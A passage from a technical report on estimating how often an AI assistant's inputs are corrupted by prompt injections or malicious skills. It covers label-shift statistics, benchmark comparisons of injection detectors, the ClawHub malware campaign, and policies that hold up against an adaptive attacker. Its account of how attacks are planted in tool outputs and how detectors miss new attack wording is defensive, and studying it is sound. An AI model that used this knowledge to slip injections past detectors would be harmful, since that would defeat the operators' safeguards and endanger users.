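with n labelled and m unlabelled inputs. The size of the shift enters through ‖w‖, the length of the vector of weights, and the quality of the classifier enters through σ, the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. If the classifier cannot distinguish two of the classes, σ is zero and the method fails. If it is perfect, σ equals the share of the rarest class in the calibration set, so a balanced set gives the best bound. Garg and colleagues' bound for the likelihood method has a sampling term that shrinks with the square root of m, plus a term for miscalibration that more unlabelled data does not reduce.

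An operator needs an interval for the particular estimate. The study of AI reviewers computes one by drawing the TPR and FPR at random from the range consistent with the calibration counts, resampling the deployment data, applying the formula, and repeating this 10,000 times. It resamples whole scientific papers because comments on the same paper are related. For web pages, the equivalent is to resample whole sites.

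### Pulling uncertain estimates towards a default

With little data, inverting the confusion matrix can turn a small sampling error into a large error in the rate. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, therefore add a penalty for large shifts. They write the weights as w = 1 + θ, where θ is zero if nothing has changed, and choose the θ that minimises

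‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖

Here Ĉ is the measured confusion matrix, b̂ is the change in the classifier's outputs between calibration and deployment, and Δ reflects the uncertainty in Ĉ. They then use w = 1 + λθ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when there is less deployment data. Their error bound improves on Lipton and colleagues' by a factor of k and has no minimum sample size, whereas the earlier bound needs roughly 3,600 labelled inputs for the detector in the example.

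The penalty pulls the estimate towards the rate in the calibration set, which is a poor default if developers chose that rate for convenience. In the example, w(corrupted) was 0.04, so θ was −0.96. Setting λ to 0.5 would give a weight of 0.52 and an estimated corruption rate of 26%, although the true rate is 2%. An operator would do better to pull the estimate towards the result of the last audit. Sipka and colleagues' method allows something similar because it accepts a prior distribution over the class shares.

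### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, proposed LEIP, a method that depends less on calibration. It first counts the predicted classes of the inputs on which the classifier is most confident. Then it works through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each prediction using the class shares counted so far and adding the result to the count. The table shows the mean squared error in the weights, multiplied by 1,000, on a set of images in ten classes with a severe shift and 2,500 labelled images for calibration.

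| Calibration | Regularised confusion matrix | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Vector scaling, which rescales each class separately | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

LEIP beats EM in every row, but calibration makes a much bigger difference. Vector scaling reduces EM's error by a factor of about 16, and switching from EM to LEIP then removes only an eighth of the remaining error. Without calibration, the confusion matrix is the safest choice. LEIP also assigns each input entirely to one class, which is risky when the corrupted class is rare. If a detector returned only a flag or no flag, as in the example above, LEIP would assign all flagged inputs to the same class and estimate either 6.7% or zero.

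In the LEIP experiments, correcting the classifier to the new class shares after a severe shift slightly raised its accuracy but considerably lowered its average recall across classes, because it found fewer members of the rare ones. In a trust policy, the same correction could mean missing more attacks. The cost rule from the second section guards against this by setting the threshold according to the harm an attack does rather than the number of errors.

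*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) treats both the class shares and the confusion matrix as uncertain, so it gives a range of plausible rates. The method also assumes that similar classes, such as cars and buses, have similar shares. Its error in the shares, summed over ten image classes, was 0.025, compared with 0.112 for black box shift estimation and 0.052 for the best earlier method. With 100 classes, the errors were 0.22, 1.62 and 0.71 respectively. A detector with two classes would gain little from the similarity assumption, but a system that distinguishes dozens of attack types might benefit. Kimura also lists EM and a maximum-likelihood method separately, with errors of 0.194 and 0.052 on the ten classes. Both maximise the same likelihood, so the gap probably reflects differences in calibration.

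Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested their estimator on a two-class problem closer to a detector's. They estimated how many of 329,832 underwater images from 2014 showed plankton, using 421,238 earlier labelled images. All the methods they compared gave about 39,150, or 12%. The 95% interval was 433 images wide with their estimator and 8,466 with a version of prediction-powered inference. Simpler methods achieved most of this narrowing. For example, weighting the labelled images by the confusion-matrix estimate gave an interval 578 images wide. These intervals are suitable for a count within one batch. Estimating the underlying rate also requires allowing for chance variation between batches, which by itself would give an interval about 730 images wide.

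### Rare attacks

None of these experiments involves a class as rare as prompt injections on the web. *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem* (Maity, Sun and Banerjee, 2020) proves that classifiers built with Lipton and colleagues' approach reduce their error as fast as possible with more data. But the proof assumes that each class makes up at least some fixed share of the inputs.

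Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Among a million inputs, it flags about 10,000 sound ones and nine corrupted ones. The number of false alarms varies by about 100 from one million to the next, which hides the nine. To get a standard error of half the true rate, which is still a crude estimate, the operator needs

m = f(1 − f) / (0.89 × 0.000005)² ≈ 500 million inputs

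where 0.89 is TPR − FPR and 0.000005 is half the rate. This assumes that the operator knows the FPR exactly. An error of nine parts per million in the FPR shifts the estimate by the entire true rate, so the operator has to know the FPR to within a few parts per million. Measuring it that precisely takes another 500 million inputs, and these need labels.

| FPR | Unlabelled inputs needed | Labelled sound inputs needed |
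|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 million | 500 million |
| 0.1% | 50 million | 49 million |
| 0.001% | 940,000 | 490,000 |

Labelling 400,000 random inputs would give the same standard error without any detector. Even in the last row, where the FPR is as low as Axelsson's scenario required, calibrating the detector takes more labels than the audit. Better estimators help only by using the scores in finer detail, and they still require the rate at which sound inputs receive each score.

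*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) met this problem when searching police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, which appears in roughly one report in a thousand. At that rate, according to the paper, the corrected count is meaningless unless the classifier almost never raises a false alarm. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports picked out by an initial search, of which 78% were genuine. An operator could do the same with pages that match a list of injection phrases. This would estimate the rate of genuine injections among the matches, but would not count injections the list misses.

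The error rates must also be measured on inputs like those the operator is counting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if widely viewed posts are harder to label, error rates from a convenient test set will give the wrong correction for a count weighted by views. The same would apply to an assistant that reads a few popular pages very often.

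### Tracking a rate that moves

The simplest way to follow a changing rate is to apply one of these estimators to a window of recent inputs. A longer window averages out more noise but lags further behind. Suppose the detector with a 5% FPR reads 10,000 inputs a day, and the corruption rate is near 2% and rising by 0.1 percentage points a day. Leaving aside the uncertainty in the TPR and FPR, the errors are:

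| Window | Noise (standard error, points) | Lag (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 3 days | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 10 days | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The best window in this case is between two and three days. A sudden jump would favour a shorter one.

Operators can usually measure a change in the rate more accurately than the rate itself, because an error in the FPR shifts the estimate for every window by nearly the same amount. If the share flagged rises from 6.7% to 8.4%, the estimated rate rises from 2.0% to 4.0%. If the FPR were really 5.5%, the correct figures would be 1.4% and 3.4%, which is still an increase of two percentage points.

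Research on online label shift provides guarantees for the same problem. In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), a system starts with labelled data and then receives a small unlabelled batch in each round, and the class shares may change every round. The paper measures performance by dynamic regret, which is the system's total loss minus the total loss from using the best model for each round. Static regret instead compares the system with the best fixed model, which is too easy a standard when the rate changes. *Online Label Shift* (2023) also uses dynamic regret, and distinguishes this setting from an easier one in which labels arrive during deployment.

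No method can keep dynamic regret low against arbitrary changes, so the guarantees depend on how much the class shares vary in total. A rough calculation for a fixed window shows how. Let T be the number of rounds, W the window length in rounds, and V the sum of all the changes in the corruption rate from one round to the next. Suppose the loss in each round grows in proportion to the error in the estimated rate. Noise then costs about 1/√W per round, or T/√W in total. Each change in the rate affects the estimates for the next W rounds, so lag costs at most about WV. Leaving out constants, the regret is

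T/√W + WV

which is smallest when W is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3), and is then proportional to V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The average regret per round is (V/T)^(1/3). It shrinks towards zero if the rate settles down or drifts ever more slowly. But an attacker who keeps alternating quiet periods with bursts makes V grow in proportion to T, and the average regret then need not shrink at all, however long the system runs.

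## Checking whether only the rate has changed

All the estimators in the previous section assume that the detector scores each class of input in deployment as it did in the calibration set. If it does not, the estimated corruption rate is wrong, and collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't correct it. For the detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, at a true corruption rate of 2%, the estimate falls to 0.9% if attackers adopt wording that the detector catches only 45% of the time. If the attacks stay the same but the FPR rises to 7%, the estimate rises to 4.3%.

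### Why the assumption often fails

Attackers can gain by changing what their attacks look like. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) allows for an adversary who changes the class shares, the inputs within each class, or both. Label shift covers only changes in the class shares. A rise in the rate may also come from a new campaign with new wording, which changes the TPR at the same time. According to *ADAPT* (2025), malicious programs change more over time than harmless ones, so misses usually increase more than false alarms.

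Sound inputs change too, because developers collect them wherever they can. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, so inputs of the same class look different depending on their source. Fomin also tested attack detectors on a whole dataset left out of their training. For detectors built on Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random malicious prompt scored higher than a random harmless one fell from 99.6% in the usual test to 91.2%.

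Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three released detectors to give a 1% false-positive rate on prompts typed directly to a model, then kept those thresholds for other inputs. On documents, the false-positive rates were 3%, 15% and 40%. Across attack types, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The detector with the 40% false-positive rate caught 31% to 35% of the attacks hidden in documents, so it flagged clean documents more often than attacked ones. With such a detector, the share of documents flagged falls as attacks become more common.

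### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text they would screen inside an agent. The text came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated workplaces for agents that include the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack, so all the outputs, 339 from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, were uncorrupted.

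To produce the injected outputs, Liu planted attacks in text that an outsider could control, such as a calendar entry or the name of a product on a marketplace. Liu then ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack's text, but AgentDojo breaks long text across lines, so the search mislabelled every output carrying one common attack as clean.

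The third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in e-mails, tables and answers about code. The table shows six of the detectors. The detection rates are for a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on the benchmark's own sound inputs, and the false-alarm rates in the table are for the default threshold.

| Detector | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Caught: BIPIA | False alarms: AgentDojo | False alarms: τ-bench |
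|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With so few detectors, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

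False-alarm rates on the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, had a correlation of 0.67, so a detector that raises more false alarms than another on one benchmark also does so on the other in roughly five cases out of six. That helps a developer choose a detector, but it is not enough for estimating ε, because the formula needs the FPR itself, and Prismor's was seven times higher on τ-bench than on AgentDojo. False-alarm rates on ordinary text did not predict those on the agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of e-mails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean outputs.

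Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs that have the same form as its training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which include none of the attacks used in the test but are the same kinds of e-mails and tables. PIGuard was also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of the attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's text did not help when the surroundings were new. Horizon-Labs, which led on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between its training sources and the benchmarks' attacks. Only these two detectors have enough published information for such an audit, so the explanation rests on few cases. An attacker who adapts to a particular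 detector would lower all the detection rates further.

### Testing whether a mixture fits the scores

The cheapest check needs no new labels. If only the rate has changed, the scores in deployment are a mixture of two distributions that the operator already has, those of the corrupted and the sound inputs in the calibration set. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, test this as follows:

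1. Mix the two calibration distributions in every proportion and find the mixture closest to the deployment scores. One measure of distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions.
2. Simulate many datasets of the same size in which label shift holds at the estimated rate.
3. Find the smallest distance for each simulated dataset. If few of these distances are as large as the real one, reject label shift.

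Suppose the scores fall into three bands:

| Score | Sound, calibration | Corrupted, calibration | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Medium | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| High | 2% | 70% | 3% |

The high scores imply a corruption rate of 1.5%, the low scores 12.5% and the medium scores 75%, so no single rate fits all three. The closest mixture has a rate of about 7% and is still off by four percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 labelled inputs per class and 10,000 from deployment.

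To check whether only the rate has changed, the operator needs the scores as well as the flags, because with two outcomes some mixture fits perfectly whenever the share flagged lies between the FPR and the TPR. The tests of Lipton and colleagues and of Saerens and colleagues in the previous section assume label shift and check whether the rate has changed, while this test checks the label shift assumption itself.

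A good fit does not prove label shift. Biswas found that the detectors gave missed attacks an average attack probability of 1% or less, which is also how they score most sound inputs. If a new kind of attack scores like sound text, the mixture still fits and the estimate counts the new attacks as sound. In *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that unlabelled inputs cannot rule out a new class. For example, scores that fit a mixture of 98% sound inputs and 2% known attacks would fit equally well if half of all inputs belonged to a new class whose scores followed that same mixture. Their method avoids this problem by assuming a particular mathematical relation between the classes.

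The test is also weak at detecting changes in the attacks when corruption is rare. Such a change can move the overall distribution of scores by at most the corruption rate, ε, which is 0.1 percentage points if 1 in 1,000 inputs is corrupted. At such low rates, the test mostly checks the sound inputs, which is still worthwhile because that is where errors in the FPR do the most damage.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged inputs

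The next check is to label a random sample of the flagged inputs and another of the unflagged ones. The corruption rate is then

ε = share flagged × corrupted share of the flagged + share unflagged × corrupted share of the unflagged

Reviewing samples of both flagged and unflagged inputs gives a range for the corruption rate, ε, however the inputs have changed. Suppose a detector flags 2% of inputs, and reviewers find 110 corrupted inputs among 200 flagged ones and none among 200 unflagged ones. The flagged inputs contribute 2% × 55% = 1.1 percentage points to ε. By the 3/n rule, the unflagged inputs could contribute up to 98% × 1.5%, or about 1.5 points. Ignoring the sampling error in the first figure, ε is between 1.1% and 2.6%.

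These 400 labels are enough to estimate the false positive rate well, at about 0.9%, but not the true positive rate. The detector may be catching every attack or missing more than half. Limiting how much the unflagged inputs could add to the corrupted share to 0.1 percentage points would take about 3,000 unflagged inputs labelled clean, so reviewers should spend most of their time on inputs that the detector passed.

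Measuring the TPR directly requires corrupted inputs that reviewers found without using the detector. If 2% of inputs are corrupted, reviewers need to label about 5,000 random inputs to find 100 corrupted ones. Unlabelled data can't replace this labelling. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), if the inputs may have changed in any way, calibration labels and unlabelled inputs do not determine the current distribution of scores in each class, but labels from deployment do.

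If the detector's estimate agrees with a random audit's, the operator can average them. Vaz and colleagues weight each estimate in inverse proportion to its expected squared error. But the detector's expected error is calculated assuming label shift. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, averaging them would hide evidence that this assumption is wrong, and the operator should use the audit alone.

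Reviewers' mistakes limit this check. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that if the labels used to judge a test can be wrong, the test's error rates, and therefore the prevalence, may be known only within a range.

### Comparing sources

The detector's overall error rates change when the mix of sources changes, even if its error rates on each source stay the same. Suppose 90% of an assistant's inputs are e-mails and 10% are tool outputs, and that ProtectAI v2 has the FPRs Liu measured, 1.2% on e-mails and 30.1% on tool outputs. With no attacks, it flags 4% of the inputs. If tool outputs grow to half of the inputs, it flags 16%, still with no attacks. An operator who still assumed an FPR of 4% and a TPR of 60% would conclude that a fifth of the inputs were corrupted.

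The operator should therefore calculate the FPR separately for each source and format and, where there are enough labelled attacks, the TPR as well. Sheltron accepts a tag for the type of input, and changing the tag on τ-bench's clean outputs from "other" to "tool result" lowered its FPR from 85.6% to 4.4%. A software update that changes how a tool formats its output could have a similar effect. Subject matter can also affect either error rate, as *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found for code and legal text.

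If ten sources are each tested at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look different by luck, so a surprising result needs a second sample. To see how much error rates typically change for a source that the assistant does not use yet, the operator can use Fomin's method of leaving out each existing source in turn. Comparing error rates cannot reveal a new style of attack that the detector misses everywhere.

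### When the TPR is known only within a range

After these checks, an operator will often have a good figure for the FPR but only a range for the TPR. The operator can then put the highest and lowest plausible TPR into the formula and report both results. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, also used a range for early Covid-19 tests, whose TPR was uncertain.

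Suppose the detector flags 2% of inputs, its FPR is 1%, and its TPR is somewhere between 15.2% and 72.2%, Prismor's rates on the two agent benchmarks. Then

lowest rate = (2 − 1) / (72.2 − 1) = 1.4%

highest rate = (2 − 1) / (15.2 − 1) = 7.0%

More unlabelled inputs would measure the 2% more precisely but would not narrow this range. Other assumptions give other ranges:

| FPR | TPR | Possible corruption rate |
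|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.2% to 72.2% | 1.4% to 7.0% |
| 0.5% to 1.5% | 15.2% to 72.2% | 0.7% to 10% |
| 1% | 4.0% to 72.2% | 1.4% to 33% |
| 1% | 2% to 100% | 1.0% to 100% |

The third row adds Prismor's TPR on BIPIA. In the last row the operator knows almost nothing about the TPR, and the corruption rate is still at least 1%. If the FPR is right, the share flagged always gives a lower limit on the corruption rate, but an upper limit depends on a minimum TPR, and an attacker can try to push the TPR below that minimum.

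Every row except the second depends on the false positive rate (FPR) being exactly 1%. Liu set each threshold using the benchmark's own uncorrupted inputs, so an operator would have to set thresholds using uncorrupted inputs from their own deployment. Replaying calls to an agent's internal tools in a clean test environment can supply those inputs, but web pages have to be labeled by people.

Inputs that the detector never scores, such as text inside images, widen the range further. If they make up 5% of all inputs and nothing is known about them, Stoye's bounds put the first row between 1.3% and 11.7%.

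An ordinary confidence interval covers sampling error but not the possibility that the classifier's true positive rate differs from the measured one. *Agent Skills in the Wild* estimates that 26.5% of skills are flawed, with a margin of about five points for sampling error. If the classifier's true positive rate on all skills were 60% instead of the 82.5% measured on the labelled ones, the estimate would be 37%.

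Even a wide range may be enough to choose a policy. If following a corrupted input does ten times as much harm as following a sound one does good, the cost rule says to ignore flagged inputs and follow the rest throughout the first row. If the TPR could be as low as 4%, the policy changes. At a corruption rate of 33%, the odds that an unflagged input is sound are then only about 2 to 1, below the 10 to 1 needed, so the assistant should ignore unflagged inputs as well.

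### Wider models of shift

Some statistical models allow more to change than the class shares. The simplest, described in *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), lets the class shares change separately for each value of a known feature, such as the source. It assumes that the distribution of the remaining features stays the same within each combination of class and source. An operator can then estimate ε separately for each source. The model handles a changing mix of sources, but not new attacks within a source.

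Factorizable joint shift is broader. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, defines it by the ratio of the new probability of an input x with class y to the old one, which must be a product of two functions:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = h(x) × g(y)

The shift is a label shift if h is constant and a covariate shift if g is constant. Under covariate shift, a given input has the same probability of being corrupted as before. Every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, attacks might become rarer while long pages become more common. But h must be the same for both classes, so the move towards long pages has to affect sound and corrupted inputs in the same way. An attacker who switches from short messages to long documents while everyone else's inputs stay the same violates this condition.

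With this additional freedom, unlabelled inputs also no longer determine the rate. The detector from the previous section was right 80% of the time, was tuned on equal shares of both classes and flagged 26% of inputs. Under label shift, the corruption rate is 10%. Under covariate shift, 80% of the flagged and 20% of the unflagged inputs are corrupted, as in the calibration set, so the rate is 0.26 × 80% + 0.74 × 20% = 35.6%. Other choices of g give any rate between 0% and 100%, each with an h that reproduces the 26%.

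Tasche narrows the choice by requiring that h average 1 within each class of the calibration set, so that only g changes the class shares. The EM procedure from the previous section can then give a solution even though label shift does not hold. The condition is another assumption about how the inputs changed, and only labelled inputs from deployment can show whether it is true.

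## Choosing a policy when an attacker sets the rate

An estimate of the corruption rate is based on inputs that have already arrived. An attacker can then change the rate, possibly in response to the operator's policy. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of shift in class shares. The shift is fixed if the operator knows or assumes the new shares, and estimated if the operator infers them from unlabelled inputs. If neither is possible, the operator treats the shift as adversarial and prepares for the worst shares within some range.

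This calculation assumes an adversary who wants the lowest possible score, whether or not one exists. Real attackers usually want something else, such as money, and stop when attacking is no longer worthwhile. Preparing for the worst rate can therefore lead to a different policy than predicting how attackers will respond.

### The least favourable rate

A minimax policy has the best worst-case score over the rates considered. A fixed policy's score changes linearly with the corruption rate ε, so its worst score over all rates from 0% to 100% is either its score on sound inputs or its score on corrupted inputs, whichever is lower.

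S*(ε) is the best score any policy can reach at rate ε. Statisticians call the rate at which S* is lowest the least favourable rate. No policy can guarantee a score above this lowest value, because none can exceed S* at that rate. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets with a Small Number of Minority Samples* (Choi and Seo, 2025) restates the classical result that the best policy for the least favourable rate is the minimax policy.

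Such a policy often does equally well on both classes. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) explains that when a policy is best at some rate, its line is tangent to S*, the curve of best results. If S* is smooth and its lowest point lies between 0% and 100%, the tangent there is horizontal, so the policy scores the same on sound and corrupted inputs. For a detector whose misses are ten times as bad as its false alarms, this happens at the threshold where the FPR is ten times the share of attacks missed.

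Equal scores on the two classes are not enough, since an assistant that never answers scores 0 on both. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* gives the extra condition that the policy must be the best one for the least favourable rate. If S* is lowest at one end of the range, the two scores can differ.

### Lowest score or largest regret

In the running example, "always follow" scores 1 − 2ε, "follow unless flagged" scores 0.92 − 0.96ε and "own knowledge" scores 0.2. S* reaches its lowest value at a corruption rate of 75% and stays there up to 100%, so the minimax choice is to ignore outside information. That makes sense if every passage might be corrupted, but at a corruption rate of 2% it scores 0.76 points less per question than "always follow".

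Regret is a less pessimistic standard. A policy's regret at rate ε is what the operator loses by not knowing the rate, which is S*(ε) minus the policy's score. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) trained neural networks to minimize the largest regret.

Regret is a convex curve minus a straight line, so it is largest at one end of the range, and the operator only has to compare 0% and 100%. "Follow unless flagged" has a regret of 0.08 at 0% and 0.24 at 100%, and "own knowledge" has 0.80 and 0. If the assistant picks "follow unless flagged" with probability p for each question and "own knowledge" otherwise, the two regrets are

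at 0%: 0.08p + 0.80(1 − p)

at 100%: 0.24p

They are equal when p is 5/6, and both are then 0.20. Including "always follow" in the mix would only increase the largest regret.

| Policy | Lowest score, any ε | Largest regret, any ε | Lowest score, ε up to 5% | Lowest score, ε up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | −1.00 | 1.20 | **0.90** | 0.60 |
| Follow unless flagged | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.87 | **0.73** |
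| Own knowledge | **0.20** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Follow unless flagged 5 times in 6, otherwise own knowledge | 0.00 | **0.20** | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the standard. An operator who dislikes random choices can use "follow unless flagged" every time, which raises the largest regret only from 0.20 to 0.24.

### Who can justify a cap

The last two columns show that the choice of policy depends on the range of possible rates. If ε can't exceed 5%, "always follow" is the best of the three policies at every possible rate, so the operator needs no detector. S* falls steadily as ε rises to 75%, so for any cap below that, the least favourable rate is the cap and the minimax policy is whichever is best there.

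An operator can justify a cap on the share of inputs an attacker corrupts only by controlling who may add inputs and how many each may add. If each employee can edit at most 1% of a company's wiki pages, an intruder who steals three accounts can corrupt at most 3% of the pages. An audit can't justify a cap, because it limits only the past rate. A source's clean record can't either, because an attacker can supply sound inputs until the operator relaxes.

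Even then, the cap has to apply to what the assistant reads, not to everything stored, as Zou and colleagues' attack on retrieval databases showed. If at most 3% of a wiki's pages are corrupted, every page about bank details could still be false. No one can provide such a cap for an assistant that searches the open web.

### ClawHub in early 2026

ClawHub is a public registry of add-on skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. At the start of February 2026, researchers at the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on it. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious, and that 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. Most came with instructions to install a "prerequisite" that was malware for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency.

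A second security team, Antiy CERT, dates the first malicious skill to January 27 and the start of the mass release to January 31, when seven attackers uploaded 386 skills (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). The known rate therefore went from zero to 12% in less than a week. An audit of 300 random skills on January 26 would have found none of these, and the 3/n rule would have put the rate below 1%.

The counts of malicious skills are more reliable than the estimates of their share of the registry. By February 5, Antiy CERT had found 1,184 malicious packages, including some that ClawHub had already removed. They came from twelve accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. On February 16, Koi counted 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700, or just under 8%. Cisco also counted more than 800 but, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026), put them at roughly 20% of the registry, which implies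 a total of only about 4,000 skills. Unit 42 reports that the security company Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed.

Rates from other collections would have been a poor guide to the rate on ClawHub. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from public registries, or 0.16%, and *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 in a collection of about 150,000. Both studies counted only confirmed cases, so the true rates may be higher. But an operator who had doubled or tripled these figures would still have set the cap far too low for ClawHub.

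Nobody could have justified a low cap there. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that each attempt required only the time to prepare a package, and that the attackers' accounts looked like those of any new publisher. ClawHub has since started hiding skills that three users report. The current rate is uncertain because three security scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all covered, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026).

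The surge also changed what malicious skills looked like. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub relied on a fake prerequisite. A detector that did not recognise this trick would have missed most of the surge, so an estimate of the malicious share based on its flags would have barely changed.

### Training for the worst class shares

With two classes and calibrated scores, an operator can usually reach the minimax policy by moving the detector's threshold. If the detector must distinguish many classes, such as dozens of attack types, developers can train it for the worst case.

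Zhang and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A standard network misclassified about 24% of the images overall but as many as 80% in some classes, so its error rate would rise sharply if those classes became common. Their method alternates between training the network on the current class weights and shifting weight towards the classes with the highest losses. The weights can move no further than a limit r from the original class shares, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

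Under the worst shifts tested, the method reduced the error rate by about 8 percentage points on the training images but only about 2.5 points on new ones. It worked best with the limit r set to 0.1, and larger limits made training unstable. For a detector trained on equal shares of sound and corrupted inputs, a limit of 0.1 would cover only corruption rates from about 30% to 70%, so a deployment where 2% of inputs are corrupted would be far outside the range.

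Choi and Seo worked with fewer examples, removing 99% of the training images from five of the ten classes in an image set. Their method shifts weight according to which class is worst, without needing an accurate error rate for each class, which is hard to get from a few examples.

| Training method | Accuracy on the worst class | Average accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2% | 56.8% |
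| Logit adjustment, which corrects for class sizes | 41.7% | 72.2% |
| Earlier minimax method | 27.4% | 64.5% |
| Choi and Seo's minimax method | 51.5% | 65.9% |

Compared with logit adjustment, the minimax model gains ten points on the worst class and loses six on average. If the same class is worst under both methods and the other nine are equally common, the minimax model is more accurate overall only when the worst class makes up more than about 45% of inputs. An attacker might cause such a shift, but an ordinary change in the mix of inputs rarely would.

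### A small inspection game

Minimax calculations ignore what the attacker gains. Suppose instead that someone who can supply an input decides whether to make it an attack, and the defender decides whether to check it. A check always catches an attack. The defender loses 1 for each check and 100 for each unchecked attack. The attacker gains 10 from an unchecked attack and loses 40 if caught.

| | Attack | No attack |
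|---|---|---|
| Check | Defender −1, attacker −40 | Defender −1, attacker 0 |
| No check | Defender −100, attacker +10 | Defender 0, attacker 0 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the defender checks everything, attacks stop and the checks become a waste, but if the defender then stops checking, the attacks return. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. With a as the share of inputs that are attacks and c as the share that the defender checks,

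the defender is indifferent when 100a = 1, so a = 1%

the attacker is indifferent when 10(1 − c) − 40c = 0, so c = 20%

The attack rate depends only on the defender's costs, and the checking rate depends only on the attacker's gains and losses. An attack rate of 1% is also where the cost rule from the second section switches from following to checking. Below that rate, the defender would stop checking and attacks would increase.

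Suppose a court more than doubles the penalty, so that a caught attacker loses 90. The checking rate falls to 10/100, or 10%, but the attack rate stays at 1% because the defender's costs have not changed. Successful attacks rise slightly, from 0.8% to 0.9% of inputs, because the defender checks fewer of the attacks. But halving the cost of a check halves the attack rate.

This result holds only if the defender checks less when attacks become rarer, and if attackers notice the change. If the defender kept checking 20% of inputs after the penalty rose, attacks would stop. There must also be enough potential attackers. If they could supply only 0.5% of the inputs, checking would never be worthwhile, and all of them would attack.

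In this equilibrium, the defender loses an average of 1 per input, 0.2 to checks and 0.8 to successful attacks, which is as much as the defender would lose by checking everything. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007) describes the remedy for a similar game between an employer and a worker who may shirk. An employer who can commit in advance to inspecting slightly more often than in equilibrium removes any reason to shirk. Here, a defender who commits to checking 21% of inputs loses 0.21 per input and suffers no attacks. The commitment has to be credible, since the defender will have to keep making checks that find nothing.

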